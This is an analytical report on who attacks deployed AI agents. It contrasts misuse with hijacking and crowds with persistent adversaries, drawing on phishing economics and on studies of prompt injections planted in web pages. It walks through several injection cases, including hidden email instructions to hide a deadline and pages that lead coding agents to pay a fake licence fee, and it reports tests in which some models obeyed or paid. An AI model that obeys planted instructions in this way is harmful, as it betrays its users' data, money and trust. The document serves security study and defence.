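# Crowds of independent attackers and single persistent adversaries against deployed AI agents

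## What are the two kinds of attacker?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model can take actions as well as write text, such as sending an email, searching a file store or changing a line of code. A deployed agent is one that people use for real work. Anyone who can type to a deployed agent, or put text where it will read it, can try to make it do something its developer or owner doesn't want. Many attackers try for a few minutes and move on, but a few choose one target and work at it for weeks, with skill and money. It is an open question whether a safeguard that is good enough against the first group also stops the second, and the answer depends first on how the two groups differ.

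The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Department of Commerce, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes how these parts work together in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The software prompts the model, reads a tool's name and inputs from the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats the cycle. For example, an assistant asked to reply to a supplier may search the mailbox, open a message, draft a reply and send it, with at least one round of the cycle for each step. CAISI notes that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

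Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in attacking three kinds of agent: agents that call tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, coding agents that work inside a software repository, and computer-use agents that look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. In January 2026, CAISI asked developers, deployers and security researchers about the security of AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption.

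### Misuse and hijacking

An attacker can reach an agent by two routes. In *misuse*, the attacker is the agent's own user, who gets it to do something harmful that its developer forbids. The model may refuse because of its training or because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the customer types. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse.

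Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported a harmless example in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. Ashley Beauchamp was trying to find a parcel and could not get the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to connect him to a person. He asked it for a joke and then for a poem about its own failings, and it produced both. It also swore at his request, although it had told him it was not allowed to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched the AI component off. The episode embarrassed the firm but did little other harm, partly because the chatbot could do hardly anything except talk. NIST warns that when a model has tools, a user can use the same general kind of attack to manipulate them and perhaps compromise the computer systems behind them.

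In *hijacking*, an outside attacker gets someone else's agent to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers usually do this through *indirect prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page, email or file and waiting for an agent to read them. Dziemian and colleagues trace the formal distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023). Greshake and colleagues wrote in the months after ChatGPT's release, when companies were rushing to connect language models to search engines and office software, and they argued that adequate safeguards were missing.

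In one harmless example, a software developer known as tmuxvim, tired of automated messages from recruiters on LinkedIn, added a note to the "About" section of their profile for any AI that might scan it. The note told the AI to call its reader "My Lord" and to write only in the English of the year 900. According to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*, at least one recruiter's message then arrived in something close to Old English. The developer had changed what the recruiter's AI wrote without ever messaging it directly, presumably without the recruiter intending it.

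The trick works because an agent's software generally joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material into a single input. An email that the agent was only supposed to summarise therefore arrives by the same channel as the instruction to summarise it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the trick as the latest form of an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a website accepts as data runs as a command to its database.

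The same weakness can do real damage. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant whether any urgent emails have come in. One of the emails is a fake marketing message with hidden instructions telling the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and has no reason to look further.

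A misuser needs what NIST calls query access, the ability to send requests to the model, and can read the answers. A hijacker needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter something that the agent will take in, and may never see how the agent responded. Misuse usually harms third parties or the company that runs the agent. Hijacking often harms the user, so suspending the user's account would punish the wrong person.

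The two routes differ in who the attacker is. Technique is a poor guide to which route an attacker has taken, since NIST notes that hijackers also use jailbreaking methods. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an agent that works in a web browser, makes the same distinction by listing harmful tasks that a user requests separately from malicious instructions on other people's websites. CAISI went further and asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, because its questions concerned the security of the agents themselves.

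### The crowd and the persistent adversary

Attackers of very different strength can use either route. A *crowd* is many attackers who act separately and each put in little effort. A *persistent adversary* is one person or organisation that keeps attacking a chosen target, learns from failure and has time, skill and money.

The persistent adversary resembles what conventional computer security calls an *advanced persistent threat*. NIST's glossary defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that may combine cyber attacks with physical attacks and deception. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts as the defender resists. The definition fits an intelligence service better than an individual. "Persistent adversary" is a somewhat wider term, since it also includes a lone expert with a motive and a month to spend on the attack.

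There is no equally settled definition of a crowd. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, by separating attackers who seek depth from attackers who seek breadth. Those who seek depth spend considerable effort on one valuable target, such as a bank, while those who seek breadth develop an attack that can reach millions of targets, each worth little. This is useful, but it sorts attackers by how many targets they have, whereas a crowd is distinguished by how many attackers it contains. To keep the two numbers separate, it helps to describe an attacker by four properties.

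- **Number of attackers.** This counts separate decision-makers. A criminal gang with twenty employees and one plan is a single attacker.
- **Effort per attacker.** Time, money and skill all belong here, and to some extent an attacker can buy one with another.
- **Knowledge of the target.** For an agent, this means knowing which tools it has, what instructions its developer gave it and what its user is likely to ask. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, observes that attacks which draw on knowledge of a particular victim usually take separate effort for each victim, which is the difference between a targeted attack and a scalable one.
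- **Learning from one another.** In the plainest sort of crowd, each person starts from nothing and a discovery dies with whoever made it. A persistent adversary learns too, but mainly from its own earlier attempts.

A typical crowd consists of many casual attackers who know little about their target and have no contact with one another, while a typical persistent adversary is a single attacker who is diligent and well informed. The lower rows of the table show cases that combine these properties differently.

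| Attacker | Number | Effort per attacker | Knowledge of the target | Learn from one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual crowd | Many | Minutes | Little | No |
| Persistent adversary | One | Weeks or more | Much, and growing | Mainly from its own failures |
| Spammer with a million inboxes | One | Moderate in total, tiny per inbox | Almost none | No |
| Forum of hobbyists | Many | Minutes to days | Little at first, then pooled | Yes |
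| Group pursuing one journalist | One | Several hours | Enough to get in | Within the group |
| Entrants in an attack competition | Hundreds | Very uneven | Much, supplied by the organisers | To some extent |

The spammer is a single actor who uses a crowd's method. One person could stop the whole campaign or change its wording overnight, though someone looking only at the volume of incoming mail might infer many attackers.

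The forum is the opposite case, and Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a mild instance of it. Developers noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot would also write computer code, and jokes about this spread online. One developer, Maksim Soltan, then built a way to use the chatbot as a free coding model. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a popular coding program and published a guide to doing the same with other companies' bots. Chipotle soon blocked this use, but dozens of copies of the project were already circulating, and most of the people who made them had no need to repeat the original investigation. The chatbot's own users did all this, so it was misuse, or at least use the company had not intended, rather than the hijacking the headline suggests.

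The journalist in the table is Mat Honan, whose case Herley discusses. His attackers broke into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. They had picked out one person, as a persistent adversary does, but the work took them hours, not weeks. Dziemian and colleagues showed the competition entrants the conversation leading up to each attack and told them exactly which harmful action to bring about. The organisers point out that a real outsider sees much less and would have to do separate reconnaissance even to learn the name of a tool. The entrants were therefore as numerous as a crowd but had information that a persistent adversary normally has to work to get.

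Motive often explains the four properties but is not one of them. Herley's analysis covers criminals who want money and give up when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Carlini and colleagues also confine their argument to financial crime, but they list other reasons for breaking into computers, including curiosity, ideology, the theft of trade secrets and national security. A hobbyist may continue for fun long after a thief would have stopped, and a state may spend far more to get a document than anyone would pay for it.

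### Two measures of harm

The damage attackers do also needs to be measured in two ways, by the total loss across everyone who uses an agent and by the largest single loss. An attack of breadth, in Carlini and colleagues' sense, can cause a very large total loss even if no single victim loses much. An attack of depth may be a single incident that ruins a company.

A count of successful attacks captures neither measure. CAISI's staff describe a set of test hijacks that vary widely in severity. In the mildest, the agent sends an innocuous email to a stranger. In the most elaborate, it sends the user's five largest files to a stranger, deletes the originals and emails the user a ransom demand. Each counts as one success. A loss that looks small can also lead to a larger one. An agent that downloads and runs a malicious program may do no visible harm at first, but it gives the attacker the means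 to start a conventional cyberattack from inside.

Which measure matters depends partly on who is asking. A company that sells an agent to thousands of customers bears something like the sum of the losses, in refunds, complaints and staff time, and may come to treat it as a running cost. A low average doesn't help a customer whose confidential plans have leaked. In both cases the loss that counts is the victim's, which can be very different from the attacker's gain. Honan lost what was on his devices, even though Herley thinks the attackers would have struggled to make any money from what they had achieved.

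### An email assistant with 100,000 users

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a software company sells an email assistant to 100,000 business users. The assistant reads and summarises each user's incoming mail, searches their old messages and shared files, and drafts and sends replies. It has the same permissions as the user, so it can open anything the user can.

One kind of attacker is a crowd of hobbyists and fraudsters. The hobbyists, mostly users themselves, try to make the assistant swear, reveal its standing instructions or do work the company never meant to pay for. Few of them intend harm, though their discoveries may help people who do. Some fraudsters buy a subscription and misuse the assistant by trying to get it to write and send scam letters. Others have no account and try to hijack assistants that belong to other people. They send emails containing hidden instructions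 to any business address they can find, hoping that an assistant reading the mail will forward an invoice or a password-reset message. These fraudsters know almost nothing about any one recipient and lose very little when an email fails.

The other kind of attacker is a single group that wants the files of one executive, who works for one of the company's customers. A competitor or a government might be paying the group. Its members know her name, her employer and roughly what they are looking for, and they can find out who writes to her and about what. They cannot type to her assistant, so they have to hijack it by getting it to read something they wrote, such as a message, an attachment or a shared document. They can also buy their own subscription and test the text on a mailbox they control, revising it based on how the assistant reacts before they send her anything. If an attempt fails,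 they have lost a few days. They have no interest in the other 99,999 mailboxes, unless one belongs to a colleague whose messages she trusts.

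## What does phishing teach about mass and targeted attacks?

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or some other trusted party to get a password or a payment. A phisher can write to millions of strangers or prepare one message for one chosen person, and someone attacking AI agents faces the same choice. Much of the economic theory of that choice comes from Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft who wanted to know why most internet users come to little harm even though many take few precautions.

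### What each attack costs

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley compares two attackers, Carl and Klara. Carl's attack is scalable, because once he has his software and a list of addresses, writing to another million people takes very little extra effort. Klara's attack is targeted, so she has to spend time on each person, and her second target takes as much effort as her first.

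For both mass and targeted attackers, the reward is the number of people attacked (N) times the share who fall for the attack (the yield, Y) times the average value extracted from each victim (V): R(N) = N × Y × V. Subtracting the cost C(N) gives the profit, P(N) = R(N) − C(N). The table shows how doubling the number of targets affects each attacker.

| | Scalable attack (Carl) | Targeted attack (Klara) |
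|---|---|---|
| Cost | C(2N) < 2C(N) | C(2N) = 2C(N) |
| Reward | R(2N) = 2R(N) | R(2N) = 2R(N) |
| Profit | P(2N) > 2P(N) | P(2N) = 2P(N) |

Carl earns more per person the more people he attacks. When Herley presented the paper, he concluded that such an attacker should attack everyone as often as possible, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). Klara's earnings per person don't rise with the number of people she attacks, so if she loses money on the average target, attacking more people increases her loss.

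A real spam campaign shows how much the cost per target can differ between mass and targeted attacks. The spammers sent 350 million emails and took in $2,800. If they only broke even, each email cost them less than a thousandth of a cent. Klara, spending an hour on each target at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same $2,800.

To match Carl's reward on the same budget, she has to make up for this gap in reach with a higher yield, a higher value per victim, or both. Writing *s* for scalable and *n* for non-scalable, Herley puts the condition as follows:

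Yₙ / Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ / Nₙ) × (Vₛ / Vₙ)

If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and Klara's victims are each worth 1,000 times as much as his, she needs at least ten times his yield to earn as much as he does.

Herley doubts that Klara, the targeted attacker, can make up for the greater reach of Carl, the mass attacker, through higher yield alone. In one experiment he cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, an improvement of 4.5 times. This is little help to someone whose rival reaches 100,000 times as many people. He concedes that yields from mass attacks can be so low (about eight in a hundred million for pharmaceutical spam) that a skilled targeted attacker might still catch up. But Klara would then be selling the same goods as Carl, and mass attackers produce so many stolen passwords and hijacked computers that the price falls while her cost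 per victim stays the same.

Carl can't simply copy her methods. If personal details raised the yield of that spam campaign 4.5 times, they would add less than three thousandths of a cent of revenue per email, so he could use them only if a program did all the work. AI-written phishing may make personal details more practical for him to use.

Klara therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average. Value has to be *concentrated*, with a few people worth a great deal and most worth little, because she can reach only a few. It also has to be *visible*, so that she can pick out the valuable victims. Wealth and fame are both highly concentrated. Herley puts the share of people in the United States with above-average wealth at under 2%. The exact share depends on how one counts wealth, but the argument holds as long as it is small. Everyone below the average is a bad prospect for Klara,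 however poor their defences, so most people never see a targeted attack.

### A break-even example

In this invented example, a mass mailer pays $1,000 to send one message to 1,000,000 people. One recipient in 10,000 falls for it, and the mailer gets $200 from each of these 100 victims. That brings in $20,000, for a profit of $19,000.

A targeted fraudster spends $50 on each target and succeeds 5% of the time. On average she pays for 20 attempts, or $1,000, to get one victim, so she profits only if a victim is worth more than that. Victims from the mass mailer's list are worth $200 each, so she would lose an average of $40 per attempt on that list, even though her success rate is 500 times his. If she can find people worth $5,000 each, she makes an average of $200 per attempt and needs 95 targets to match his $19,000.

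Suppose a new filter stops 95% of the attacks that would have worked. The mass mailer now gets only five victims and $1,000, exactly what he spent, so he has no reason to continue. If the filter works equally well against the targeted fraudster, her success rate falls to 0.25% and her break-even point rises to $20,000 per victim. She would also have to give up most of her targets, but a finance director who can approve a million-dollar payment would still be worth attacking.

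### Why most possible attacks never happen

Security engineers have traditionally reasoned about one attacker and one defender, whom Herley's article on scale calls Mallory and Alice. Mallory has a list of possible attacks and tries them until one works. Alice is only as safe as her weakest defence, so she has to block every attack on the list, including any she has never heard of.

Herley accepts this reasoning for some targets but argues that it can't hold for everyone. There were about two billion internet users when he wrote. Even with two million attackers, there would have been a thousand users for each attacker, so most users could not have had a determined attacker of their own. The model also gives a user no way to set priorities, because if she must block every attack, blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none.

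Florêncio and Herley note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that users are harmed less often than the weakest-link model predicts. In a survey they cite, 90% of users shared a password between accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

Their alternative sets a population of attackers against a population of users. Each attacker wants money, knows none of the users personally and chooses one method to try on a large number of them. In slightly simplified notation, his expected profit is:

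U = (1 − F) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user *i* falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and F is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud in time. The sum runs over everyone he attacks, so his income depends on how careful they are as a group, and one careless user hardly changes it. Florêncio and Herley call this a *sum-of-efforts* defence.

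They apply this to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% and the bank username for 1%. If these conditions are independent, one user in a million meets all three. An attacker has to process a million people to get into one account, so the method looks easy only to someone who already knows which user to try it on. Anyone else who uses the same method gets into the same account, so if 100 attackers try it, each can expect a hundredth of the money.

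Other attacks work, but attackers have easier alternatives. Researchers found a way around the PIN check on European payment cards. Thieves had little use for it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection.

Some attacks succeed technically but produce no money. A thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a *mule*, someone who accepts a transfer that the bank can reverse and sends the money on in a way that the bank can't reverse. Herley explains that a mule can make only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. He reports that sellers ask fractions of a penny on the dollar for stolen credentials.

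As a result, a user with a terrible password stays safe as long as too few others share that weakness to make exploiting it worthwhile. This protection disappears when an attacker wants that specific user, a case Florêncio and Herley treat separately. Such an attacker chooses the method with the best chance of success for its cost, which is the user's weakest link, and they agree that the user then cannot safely neglect any defence. Their model leaves out advanced persistent threats and attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or a wish for fame. The sum-of-efforts argument therefore describes a crowd of thieves, and the weakest-link argument is still the right one for a persistent adversary.

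### Why some scammers make themselves obvious

A mass attacker still has to select his victims if a later stage of the fraud takes human labour. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this to explain why scammers who offer strangers a share of a fortune, and gradually get them to send money, so often mention Nigeria. Many readers already associated Nigeria with fraud, and the scammers could presumably have invented a different location along with the rest of the story. Yet on a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the fortune and another 34% named some other West African country.

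Herley's explanation is that the email costs almost nothing to send but every reply leads to a long correspondence. A person who replies, exchanges messages for a week and then sees through the story has cost the scammer a week's work for nothing. In the language of statistics this person is a *false positive*, someone who looked like a victim and wasn't. The scammer's expected return is:

E = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

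The density *d* is the share of the population who are viable, meaning they would eventually pay. The scammer pursues a fraction *t* of the viable people and a fraction *f* of everyone else. He gains G from each viable person he pursues and loses C on each non-viable person he pursues. If he pursues everyone, *t* and *f* are both 1, and he makes a profit only when d > C / (G + C). For example, if one person in a hundred is viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.

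The scammer cannot observe gullibility directly, so he writes an email that mostly gullible people will answer. An absurd story puts off almost everyone who would have wasted his time. It also puts off some people who would have paid, but he can accept that loss because the time-wasters are far more numerous.

As viable victims become rarer, the number an attacker can profitably exploit falls faster than their share of the population. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If one person in ten is viable, his most profitable policy is to pursue about 82% of the viable people. If only one in a hundred is viable, it is to pursue 34% of them, because pursuing more would bring in too many false positives. The tenfold drop in density therefore reduces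 his number of victims about 24-fold. He can't easily improve his judgement, since he would need data on many past victims.

Besides blocking attacks, defenders can add plausible false victims, which lowers the density of real ones. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already do this by drawing scammers into pointless conversations.

Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails is less certain than his mathematics. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted the emails sent but has no data on which ones succeed. Beginners may use the familiar format because it takes little effort, and mostly fail, while a smaller number of emails with other stories may be more profitable. In that case, false positives would still waste scammers' effort, but they would not explain why so many emails mention Nigeria.

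### Phishing as an overused commons

Mass attackers also reduce one another's income. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) describe phishing as a *tragedy of the commons*, in which people overuse a limited resource that is open to everyone. They adapt a model from the economics of fishing, with money in place of fish.

The model starts with a pool of money that phishers could steal. Each theft takes money out of the pool and may make the victim more careful with whatever is left. New money enters at a limited rate. When there is little phishing, extra effort raises the total stolen, but beyond some point it depletes the pool so much that the total falls. A single criminal controlling all phishing would stop before that point, but independent phishers go past it because each looks only at his own return, and newcomers keep arriving as long as phishing pays better than their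 other options.

Phishing effort levels off when an hour of it brings in, on average, no more than it costs. Most of that cost is what the phisher could have earned by doing something else. Total revenue R(E) then equals total cost, a × E, where *a* is the cost of a unit of effort and E is the total effort. Phishers as a group therefore make no profit beyond an ordinary wage. A large volume of phishing emails may be a sign that phishing is paying badly, much as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish are scarce.

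Cheaper phishing therefore leads to less stolen money in total. A new tool lowers the cost *a*, so people put in more effort until the return falls to match it, which depletes the pool further. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return. The total falls only if phishers have already passed the point where extra effort reduces it and the new tool leaves the pool unchanged. A tool that deceived people who had never fallen for phishing before would enlarge the pool, and the total stolen could then rise.

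Herley and Florêncio also estimate that phishing victims in the United States lose about $61 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of an industry survey's estimate. From two measurement studies, they infer that 0.37% of the country's 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year. They assume that half of these people had an account compromised and that each lost $200, the median in the survey. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market for stolen data. If they had shared the $61 million equally, each would have received about $540.

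Herley and Florêncio warn that their figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the competing surveys were very weak. One survey of 4,000 people put national losses at $367 million based on about three phishing victims. Herley and Florêncio used the median loss because a few exaggerated answers can distort an average. But a median also hides rare, very large losses, which are the kind a targeted attacker tries to cause. Their estimate is therefore better evidence about ordinary phishers than about the worst losses phishing can cause.

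Herley and Florêncio argue that many phishers probably quit because the pay is so poor, but that stories of easy money attract others to replace them. Experienced criminals may earn more by selling tools and services to these newcomers than by phishing.

### Objections to the economic account

Herley's condition that gain must exceed cost applies to thieves, but not to hobbyists or states. Counting whatever a state values as gain would extend the condition to states, but it would then predict very little, because outsiders rarely know what a particular document is worth to a foreign government. Herley notes that the traditional model applies again if the gain is infinite. No real gain is infinite, but one that far exceeds any likely cost has much the same effect.

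Attackers can also misjudge an attack's value, and an unprofitable attack can still harm people. In an example from Herley's 2012 paper, a scammer overestimates the density of viable victims tenfold, the gain relative to cost fivefold, and his own ability to recognise a good prospect. His return is nearly 7,000 times smaller than he expected. He has an economic reason to stop, but he may harm many people before he realises this, and another scammer who is just as optimistic may replace him.

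Defenders make the opposite mistake when they assume that nobody would want what they have, as the executive's trusted colleague in the email assistant example easily could. Ransom also complicates Herley's case that stolen access is worth little, because much of his evidence concerns goods that a thief has to use or sell elsewhere. A thief who locks up someone's files can sell them back to their owner, who may pay a large sum for family photographs or old invoices that nobody else wants. Herley mentions ransomware only briefly, as a strategy that works best against people without good backups.

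An attacker's profit is a poor measure of the damage. If each of the 1,000,000 recipients in the hypothetical mailing spends five seconds deleting the message, together they lose almost 1,400 hours. At $20 an hour, that is nearly $28,000, more than the $20,000 that the mailer steals. Herley accepts that the harm broadcast attacks do to people who never fall for them may be many times what the attacker gains from those who do. In Herley and Florêncio's model, having more phishers would lower the total stolen, which seems to be a reason to encourage phishing. They reject the idea because they think the loss of trust in email and online commerce matters more than the stolen money.

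### From inboxes to agents

The distinction between fixed costs and costs per target applies to attacks on agents with little change. Fraudsters who email every business address they can find are in Carl's position, and a group that wants one executive's files is in Klara's. Both must still turn access into something they want. For example, a thief who gets an assistant to forward him an invoice must still persuade somebody to pay the wrong account.

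Differences between people give them some protection against mass phishing, because they choose different passwords and believe different stories. Users of AI agents get less of this protection, since all 100,000 users of the email assistant depend on the same software. A text that works on one assistant may work on many others, and an attacker can reach them all by planting it on a page they read. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker spends $500 on writing and placing such a page and that 20,000 assistants read it. He breaks even at 2.5 cents per reader. If one assistant in a hundred obeys, he needs an average of $2.50 from each of those 200 mailboxes.

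Florêncio and Herley's careless user is safe because enough other people are careful. A user of the email assistant benefits much less from other people's caution, because all users rely mostly on the developer's safeguards. Sharing those safeguards can also help the defence, since one correction by the developer may protect everyone at once. Herley points out that mass attacks are also conspicuous, and a page that thousands of agents have read is more likely to be noticed than a single email to an executive. An attacker with an unusually good method therefore has a reason to keep it for valuable targets.

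Shared software also saves Klara some work. Text that works on the group's own subscription has a fair chance of working on the executive's assistant too. The group must still research each target, but it can reuse the technical work on the next executive.

A hijacker may have less need than Klara to know in advance who is worth attacking. She has to judge a victim's value from outside, but the email assistant can open everything its user can, so a hijacker could make it search for valuable material after the attack has succeeded. He loses almost nothing if it finds nothing, whereas the Nigerian scammer spends hours corresponding with each false positive. Without that work, attacking everyone is profitable even when viable victims are extremely rare. The hijacker has to be selective again whenever a person must finish the job, for example by negotiating a ransom.

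Stolen passwords are cheap partly because banks stop or reverse many fraudulent transfers. Whether a company can undo what a hijacked agent has done depends on the action. It may recover a payment if it notices quickly enough, and it can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a confidential plan once a competitor has seen it.

The economics of phishing is least useful for understanding misuse. Phishers search a large population for people who will fall for their story, while everyone who tries to misuse the email assistant faces the same safeguards, and many of them want amusement more than money. The commons model also fits poorly, because money stolen by one phisher is no longer there for the next, while a jailbreak that works for one user can keep working for others until the developer closes the gap. Misusers compete with one another only if they try to make money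 from what the assistant gave them, as when several fraudsters send their new scam letters to the same people.

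## Who is attacking agents in practice?

The economics of phishing suggests that fraudsters should plant instructions where thousands of agents will read them. To find out whether they do, researchers have searched archives of the web for planted text, email security companies have searched their customers' mail, and AI companies have described the accounts they shut down. The kind of attacker each group finds depends heavily on where it looks.

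### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then had the company's Gemini model judge whether each phrase fit the page's subject or was out of place, and checked the results by hand. These later steps were needed because most of the first matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web injections with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below it, and even a warning like this can look like an attack.

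Most of the injections Google found were mild. Some site owners told AI readers to change their tone as a prank, and others explained how they wanted a summary to read. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some owners tried to keep AI away altogether, one of them by luring it to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data and others told the agent to delete the user's files, but these looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individuals. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

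Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The figure is therefore better evidence of growing interest than of a large threat.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the missing counts for a slightly earlier date. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Two reviewers labelled the 27,860 matches, similar ones in groups and the rest one by one, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for a machine. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

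Their headline total is higher, at 15,387, because they also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, directly for suspicious phrases. The 3,312 injections they confirmed that way help describe what people write, but not how common such injections are.

### How many people planted them?

The number of injections is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of all cases. One template appears on 1,463 pages across only two hosts, so one or two site owners may be responsible for almost a tenth of all cases.

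Counting hosts can give the wrong number of attackers too. Another template appears on 1,018 hosts, nearly always once per host. Almost exactly as many hosts carry an injection in one custom header, a line that a web server sends before the page. These are probably the same hosts. They could belong to a thousand owners who copied the same template, or to one company that configured a thousand servers. The researchers found heavy reuse but no evidence of coordination. On a jobs site, counting hosts can instead understate the number of attackers, since one host may carry advertisements by many unconnected employers.

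In the archive sample, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, placed 18%, and ordinary visitors placed under 2%. Anyone trying to reach agents through someone else's site would normally have to be a contributor or a visitor, unless they broke into the server.

The researchers also inferred the aim of each text. An injection can have more than one, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

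| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the first row as offensive and the second and third as defensive. The offensive label is debatable, because nearly all of the first row consists of requests for useless output, such as random numbers or repeated nonsense, and the main targets across the sample are scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. A site owner who never agreed to be scraped may well regard these requests as self-defence. Only 157 injections contained commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database.

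Many of these texts are also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. This is more like a "keep out" sign than a criminal campaign, where the attacker would probably change the wording or move to a new site once defenders noticed.

### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. One form was plain text without markup. The other three kept some or all of the page's structure, including the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers.

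Small models obeyed the injection in 8% of the plain-text trials, and the other groups of models in 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all models, the rate fell from 3.9% on plain text to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, and to 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Some of that drop came from failed trials. The longer inputs exceeded what some models could read, and about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the complete-response trials ended in an error, so the model could not obey. In six trials, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

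Closed-source models, the kind behind many commercial products, obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. At that rate, a page read by 20,000 assistants would influence about 125 of them. But switching to German on request is much less serious than handing over an invoice, and the models tested had no tools that could do harm. The sample also consisted of text people had already put on the web, most of it simple and untested. A group that tested its text on a copy of the target would probably do better.

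### Pages that ask agents for money

By July 2026, some planted pages had a clearly criminal purpose. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as the documentation for Python software. The owner filled it with keywords so that a coding agent searching for help would find it. Text hidden from human visitors, repeated in the data the page supplies to search engines, presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. The page accepted payment by card or cryptocurrency and issued a fake licence key in return.

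Charging three dollars makes sense for an attacker who hopes to reach many agents, since a small charge may go unchecked. The same page also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler, a security company, traced it to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub with ten projects, each linked to a similar website, so one actor was apparently behind all ten. They were named as services for tasks like restaurant bookings and visa applications.

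Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool that had no spending limit but moved no real money, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and carried hidden text that labeled its address as official. No model accepted the imitation when it also saw the real site. Without the real site, one model accepted the imitation when it appeared alongside other web sources, and another accepted it when it appeared alone.

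These tests show that the pages could work, but not that anyone lost money to them. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Incident counts based on that monitor would include a theft that the original investigators never documented.

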